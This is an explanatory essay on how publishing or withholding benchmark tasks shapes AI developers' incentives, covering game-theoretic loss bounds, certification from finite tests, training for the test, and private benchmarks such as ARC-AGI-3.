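Weighting can't make up for a shortage of one kind of task. A developer with 475 Python tasks and 25 Java tasks who expects an even split must give each Java task a weight of 10. If the model passes half the tasks in both languages, the weighted score is about as precise as a score from 95 tasks in the right proportions, because half of the weighted score depends on only 25 tasks.

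### What published and withheld tasks reward

Suppose the evaluator cares about software repairs in three languages, and the developer can build either of two models.

| Language | Share of true performance | Python specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 50% | 80% | 74% |
| Java | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Rust | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| All three, weighted | | 58% | 70% |

If the evaluator publishes a test of only Python tasks, the developer builds the specialist, which scores 80% instead of 74%. The evaluator loses 12 points of true performance. This happens even without contamination, however many Python tasks the test contains.

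Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set that leaves out some tasks can rule out such a loss. Their proof adds one unpublished task on which a different model does so well that it becomes the best overall. The developer has no reason to choose that model, because the extra task doesn't affect the score. This is a worst-case result. If skill at Python carried over fully to Java and Rust, a developer rewarded only for Python would build the best model anyway.

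Now suppose the evaluator keeps the tasks secret, and the developer expects 80% Python and 20% Java. The expected score is 72% for the specialist and 73.2% for the generalist, so the developer builds the generalist. It would do so whenever it expected more than one task in six to be in Java. The evaluator also gets a model that is better at Rust, which the developer never considered, even though the evaluator may not have a single Java task. Secrecy works here because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

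Hiding individual tasks is therefore not enough, because a developer who knows that the test contains only Python will build the specialist without having seen any of them. Competition could also push a developer to build the specialist, since a rival who correctly guessed that the test was all Python and did so would score 80% on it, compared with 74% for the generalist. The game leaves out this pressure because it has only one developer.

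Truong and colleagues also bound the evaluator's loss when it scores the model on one randomly drawn task. Let U be a model's true performance and R its expected score under the developer's belief. Call the model with the highest U "best" and the one with the highest R "chosen". Then

U(best) − U(chosen) = [U(best) − R(best)] + [R(best) − R(chosen)] + [R(chosen) − U(chosen)].

The bracket R(best) − R(chosen) can't be positive, because the developer chose the model with the highest R. The other brackets compare averages of the same scores under different weights. The *total variation distance* between the belief and the tasks' social relevance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If no two models' scores differ by more than B on any task, then

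loss ≤ 2B × TV.

(The published theorem has 4B instead of 2B because its proof takes a looser step.) In the example, B is 30 points. If the developer expects 80% Python and 20% Java, the TV is ½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3, so the loss is at most 18 points. The actual loss is zero. If the developer expects 90% Python and 10% Java, the limit is 24 points. In that case the developer builds the specialist, and the loss is 12 points.

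The theorem assumes a developer who cares only about the expected score and can find the model that maximises it. The bound is useful only if the developer's belief is also close to the tasks' social relevance. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are not always measurable or consistent.

### Three errors, and the one that more tasks reduce

A real developer can go wrong in three ways, and a larger sample helps with only one of them.

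| Error | In the coding example | Does a larger n reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer samples too few tasks | The specialist looks better by luck | Yes, roughly as 1/√n |
| The developer has a wrong belief about the test | It expects 90% Python, but the evaluator tests 60% | No |
| The evaluator's tasks miss part of what matters | The evaluator has no Rust tasks | No |

The 1/√n rate is the same as in the earlier bound for K fixed candidates. Truong and colleagues prove a version for a developer who can choose from a whole class of models and whose own sample follows its belief. Their guarantee includes the class's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well models in the class can fit random noise on n tasks. For many standard classes, this complexity also falls as 1/√n. A class that contains a model for every possible set of memorised answers can fit any noise perfectly, so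 the guarantee gives no useful bound for that class.

Testing on more tasks can even increase the loss if the developer's belief about the task proportions is wrong. Suppose the developer draws tasks in the proportions it expects, tests both models on them and keeps the higher scorer. If the two models' results are independent, the outcomes are as follows.

| Expected test | Developer's tasks | Chance of choosing the specialist | Average loss of true performance, in points |
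|---|---|---|---|
| 80% Python, 20% Java | 500 | 34% | 4.0 |
| 80% Python, 20% Java | 50,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% Python, 10% Java | 500 | 81% | 9.7 |
| 90% Python, 10% Java | 50,000 | almost 100% | 12.0 |

With the less accurate belief, the developer sometimes picks the better model by chance when the sample is small. Using a hundred times as many tasks prevents these lucky choices and so increases the loss.

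A mistaken belief about the test can also make up for a gap in it. A developer who wrongly expects Java on a test that has none builds the generalist. Correcting that belief lowers true performance by 12 points. An evaluator with an incomplete test might therefore not want the developer to learn what it contains.

### How many tasks to reveal

A single random task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator would want to use more. Truong and colleagues call the number of tasks the evaluator uses k, and the number the developer draws for its own use n. In each round of their repeated game, the evaluator scores the model on k tasks, publishes the average, and lets the developer see those tasks, so the developer learns more than it would from the scores alone.

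A larger k lowers the score's variance, which is about σ²/k, but it also teaches the developer faster. After t rounds the developer has seen m = kt tasks. If there are N tasks in total and the developer's initial belief counts as much as N observations, the updated belief is a weighted average:

N/(m + N) × initial belief + m/(m + N) × observed frequencies.

With 400 tasks and k = 10, the observed tasks have a weight of 20% after ten rounds and 50% after forty. If the initial belief matched the tasks' social relevance, the loss is at most 4B × m/(m + N). This result depends heavily on how much weight the developer gives its initial belief. The theorem's wording gives that belief the weight of one observation, but the proof gives it the weight of N. Under the theorem's wording, the first observed task would already have a weight of 50%.

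The evaluator can respond by changing what it tests. In each round of the extended game, it finds a gap in its coverage, for instance through user complaints about Rust, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near that gap. After ten rounds with ρ = 0.1, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the original bias remains, plus some error from randomness in the corrections. Observations also become outdated, so the number of useful ones levels off at about k/ρ.

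Truong and colleagues combine the two costs of k in one formula,

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρN + k),

and choose the k that makes it smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(ρN + k) = k√(ρN), so

best k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ).

With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a score spread σ of 0.5, ρN is 40 and

best k = 0.5 × 40 / (6.32 − 0.5) ≈ 3.4.

| Tasks revealed per round | Score variance | Bound on the loss | Sum |
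|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

A score based on three or four pass/fail tasks has a standard error of 25 to 29 points, which is too large for comparing models. The formula gives such a small k partly because it adds a loss in units of score to a variance in squared units. The best k shouldn't depend on the units, but measuring scores in percentage points instead of fractions multiplies the loss by 100 and the variance by 10,000, which raises the best k for the same benchmark to 151.

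Replacing the variance with the standard error puts both terms in the same units and gives a best k of about 5.5. That is still tiny, because the other term is an upper bound on the loss and could be far above the actual loss. That term also omits the factor 4B from the earlier theorem. If the factor is restored with B = 1, the original formula gives a best k of 1.6. These numbers are less believable than the general conclusion that an evaluator can reveal more if it corrects its tests faster. To choose k, an evaluator would have to estimate the actual loss and decide how much it values precision.

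### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro. They fitted a statistical model that uses eight latent skills to explain how 48 AI systems answered 13,542 items. The fitted model shows how much of each skill an item requires. They then built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of these, which used only four of the eight skills.

The answers of the 48 systems are the only observed data. The researchers simulated the developer, its beliefs, its training and the evaluator's corrections. A "model" in the game is a list of eight skill levels with a fixed total, so it can specialise in one skill only by being weaker in others. In real training, practice on one kind of task may improve performance on others.

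The developer neglected the four hidden skills no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. When the evaluator withheld its tasks, a developer who knew about all eight skills and sampled enough tasks came close to the best possible result. A developer who knew about fewer skills did worse.

In the repeated game, the plotted loss stayed below about 0.006, or 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, over 200 rounds with 1 to 32 tasks revealed per round. Without correction the loss grew throughout, and with correction it rose and then fell. The theoretical bound is far higher. With 32 tasks per round and no correction, m/(m + N) reaches 0.94 by the last round, which is more than 150 times the largest plotted loss even before multiplying by 4B. A separate map of total losses, which goes up to 64 tasks per round, includes totals of 7.8 over the 200 rounds. That is an average of about 4 points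 per round, much more than one would expect from doubling the number of tasks per round.

The formula for the best k did poorly in the same simulation. At a correction rate of 0.01, it gave 9.7, but the simulated best was 3. At 0.1, it gave 11.5 and the simulated best was 34, although Truong and colleagues point out that the total cost hardly changes over a wide range around that value. They set σ to √2 for these comparisons, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

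Truong and colleagues also use the skill model to argue that an evaluator doesn't need to cover every task. If two tasks require nearly the same skills, testing one gives nearly the same incentive as testing the other. An auditor could then look for a few missing skills instead of thousands of missing tasks.

### When a subset of tests can certify a whole family

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They begin with an evaluator who wants to know a model's average performance in each of m environments, such as m customers with different mixes of work.

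If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately. To get every average right to within ε, it needs a number of tests of order m/ε². If the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw one set of tasks from a common distribution q and reweight the results for each customer. A task's weight is its probability under the customer's distribution p divided by its probability under q. The number of tests needed is then of order

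(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. V measures the lack of overlap. For each customer, the evaluator computes Σ p²/q − 1 over all tasks, and V is the largest of these values when q is chosen to make it as small as possible.

Suppose every customer uses Python and Java, with a Python share anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the tasks within each language are the same for everyone. An even split is the best q, and the most extreme customers give

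1 + V = 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.36.

A thousand such customers need hardly more tests than one customer, apart from the logarithm, but a thousand customers each with a separate language need about a thousand times as many. Wu and colleagues prove that the logarithm is unavoidable even when V is small, and they extend the method to some infinite families of environments.

A developer can use the same calculation to see when reweighting can repair a mismatch. For the sample with 5% Java and an expected test with 50%, Σ p²/q is 5.26, and 500/5.26 gives the 95 effective tasks calculated earlier. If the expected test includes Rust and the sample has none, p²/q is infinite and no weighting will help. Wu and colleagues also assume that the evaluator knows all the environments in advance, so their method doesn't cover tasks nobody has thought of.

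Claims about strict rules are much harder to certify. Suppose a model should add any two numbers below 2²⁰, roughly a million. There are 2⁴⁰ such problems, about 1.1 trillion, and the evaluator wants to know how many of them the model gets wrong, to within 500. One possible model makes no mistakes. Another fails on 1,001 consecutive problems, starting at a random place in the list. An evaluator who tries T problems hits the faulty stretch with a probability of at most

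1,001 × T / 2⁴⁰,

which stays below one quarter for up to about 275 million tests. When all the tests pass, the evaluator can't tell the two models apart, and any single estimate will be off by more than 500 for at least one of them. Choosing the tests cleverly, or adapting them to earlier answers, doesn't help.

Wu and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. They expect something similar for neural networks and transformers but don't prove it. The result matters for claims that a model never does something, because a developer or an attacker may care about exactly those 1,001 inputs. It doesn't make average scores unreliable, since the faulty model is still right on more than 99.9999999% of problems.

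Certification becomes possible again when the evaluator knows how a model can fail. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the system computes some parity function, twenty random tests will expose a wrong one with more than 99.9999% probability. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models, whose errors can be concentrated in a small region of the input space.

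### Training for the test task

Developers seem to adapt their models to the kinds of tasks evaluators publish. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already received much of this kind of training.

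To check this explanation, the researchers recreated the lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Memorised test questions could also explain a high MMLU score, so the researchers changed the format of other benchmarks. Evaluators usually run ARC Challenge and the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag without listing the options, and instead measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models led by only 0.1 and 1.2 points. When the researchers listed the options as MMLU does, the lead grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they removed the list from MMLU, the lead shrank to 0.8 points. The questions were the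 same in both formats, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, and the newer models were mainly better at multiple-choice tests.

That improvement is real for an evaluator who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but it reflects distribution mismatch for one who uses MMLU to measure knowledge. The mismatch also changes which models look best. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia, and afterwards no family stood out.

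Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. Equal preparation is nearly the opposite of withholding the tasks, and the two approaches suit different problems. It requires task-specific training data and the ability to fine-tune every model, which an outside evaluator of a closed commercial model may not have. It also can't prepare a model for a danger that the evaluator hasn't thought of. Withholding tasks might lead a developer to work on such a danger, but only if the developer has thought of it and believes the evaluator may have too.

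### Private benchmarks and what outsiders can check

Most of the tasks in ARC-AGI-3, a current benchmark, are not public. Each task puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar grid world without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, there are 25 public environments, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The organisers publish individual results only for the public environments, and don't accept public scores as a measure of progress because developers can tune their systems to those environments.

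The organisers don't publish "semi-private" tasks but do send them to commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes some risk of leakage for the previous version of the benchmark, because the tasks pass through the companies' systems.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private environments with the standard harness (the program that runs the model in the test) and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. Both scores come from withheld tasks, so the 37-point difference isn't a gap between public and private performance. Someone who saw only one score could badly misjudge the model, no matter how well ARC Prize had protected the tasks.

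A comparison between public and withheld tasks can reveal tuning, but small sets make it imprecise. In 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on 400 public tasks of the original benchmark and on 100 semi-private ones meant to detect overfitting. The score on the semi-private tasks was 75.7% with the cheaper of two settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). If a system's true performance were 75.7% on both kinds of task, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of

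√(0.757 × 0.243 × (1/100 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.048,

so a gap of up to about 9 points could be chance. A larger gap could still mean that the withheld tasks are harder. One entrant in the current competition found that checks on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score, as ARC Prize (2026) reports, and any of these causes could be responsible.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers compete for 51 groups of customers on 13 benchmarks. It measures the gap between a model's published score on a benchmark and how well the model meets the needs of the customers for whom that benchmark is most relevant. In runs where language models made the developers' decisions, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three.

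The cause was that the simulation's private tests weighted skills such as reasoning and knowledge somewhat differently from the public ones. The private version of a clinical benchmark, for example, gave more credit for reasoning, at which the simulated models were already strong. Scores rose although the models were no more useful to the customers. When the private tests kept the public tests' weights, no benchmark's gap moved consistently in either direction.

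These results don't test the incentive in Truong and colleagues' game. In the runs where developers followed simple rules, they couldn't tell which benchmarks were private, and almost all the change came from the scoring rather than from what they built. Dave and colleagues also chose the skill weights and customer needs themselves, and they present the results as hypotheses. Their simulation still shows that a private test can be a worse measure than the public one it replaces if its mix of tasks is different.

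Outsiders can only discover such a problem if they can examine the tasks. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can be harder to audit and can reduce public accountability. It also matters who controls the private tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that private incentives lead to too few independent benchmarks and too many that make their creators look good, and that the temptation to influence a benchmark grows with the stakes. Truong and colleagues cite OpenAI's investment in benchmarks such as FrontierMath as a sign that developers know a great deal about what to test. The same investment could give a developer influence over the test, or knowledge of it that its competitors lack.

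An evaluator could let outsiders partly check a secret test by publishing a random sample of it, say 100 of 1,000 tasks. If outsiders find no faulty tasks in the sample, the rule of three puts the share of faulty tasks in the whole test below about 3%. If they find no Rust tasks, the same limit applies to Rust, and they can ask the evaluator to add some. But the developer can also see the sample and conclude that it needn't work on Rust.

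An evaluator could avoid this by publishing tasks only after their last use and testing new areas in the next round, but that requires a steady supply of new tasks. Truong and colleagues report that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Alternatively, an independent auditor could inspect the secret tasks and report publicly on their quality and coverage, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

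Evaluators have a strong reason to keep individual tasks secret, because secrecy prevents memorisation and an auditor can still check the tasks. Hiding the mix of task types is harder to justify. If the mix matches what matters, a developer who knows it and optimises for it does no harm, because the distance in the bound is zero. Hiding the mix is useful only when the test has gaps, and it then keeps outsiders from seeing those gaps and getting them fixed.
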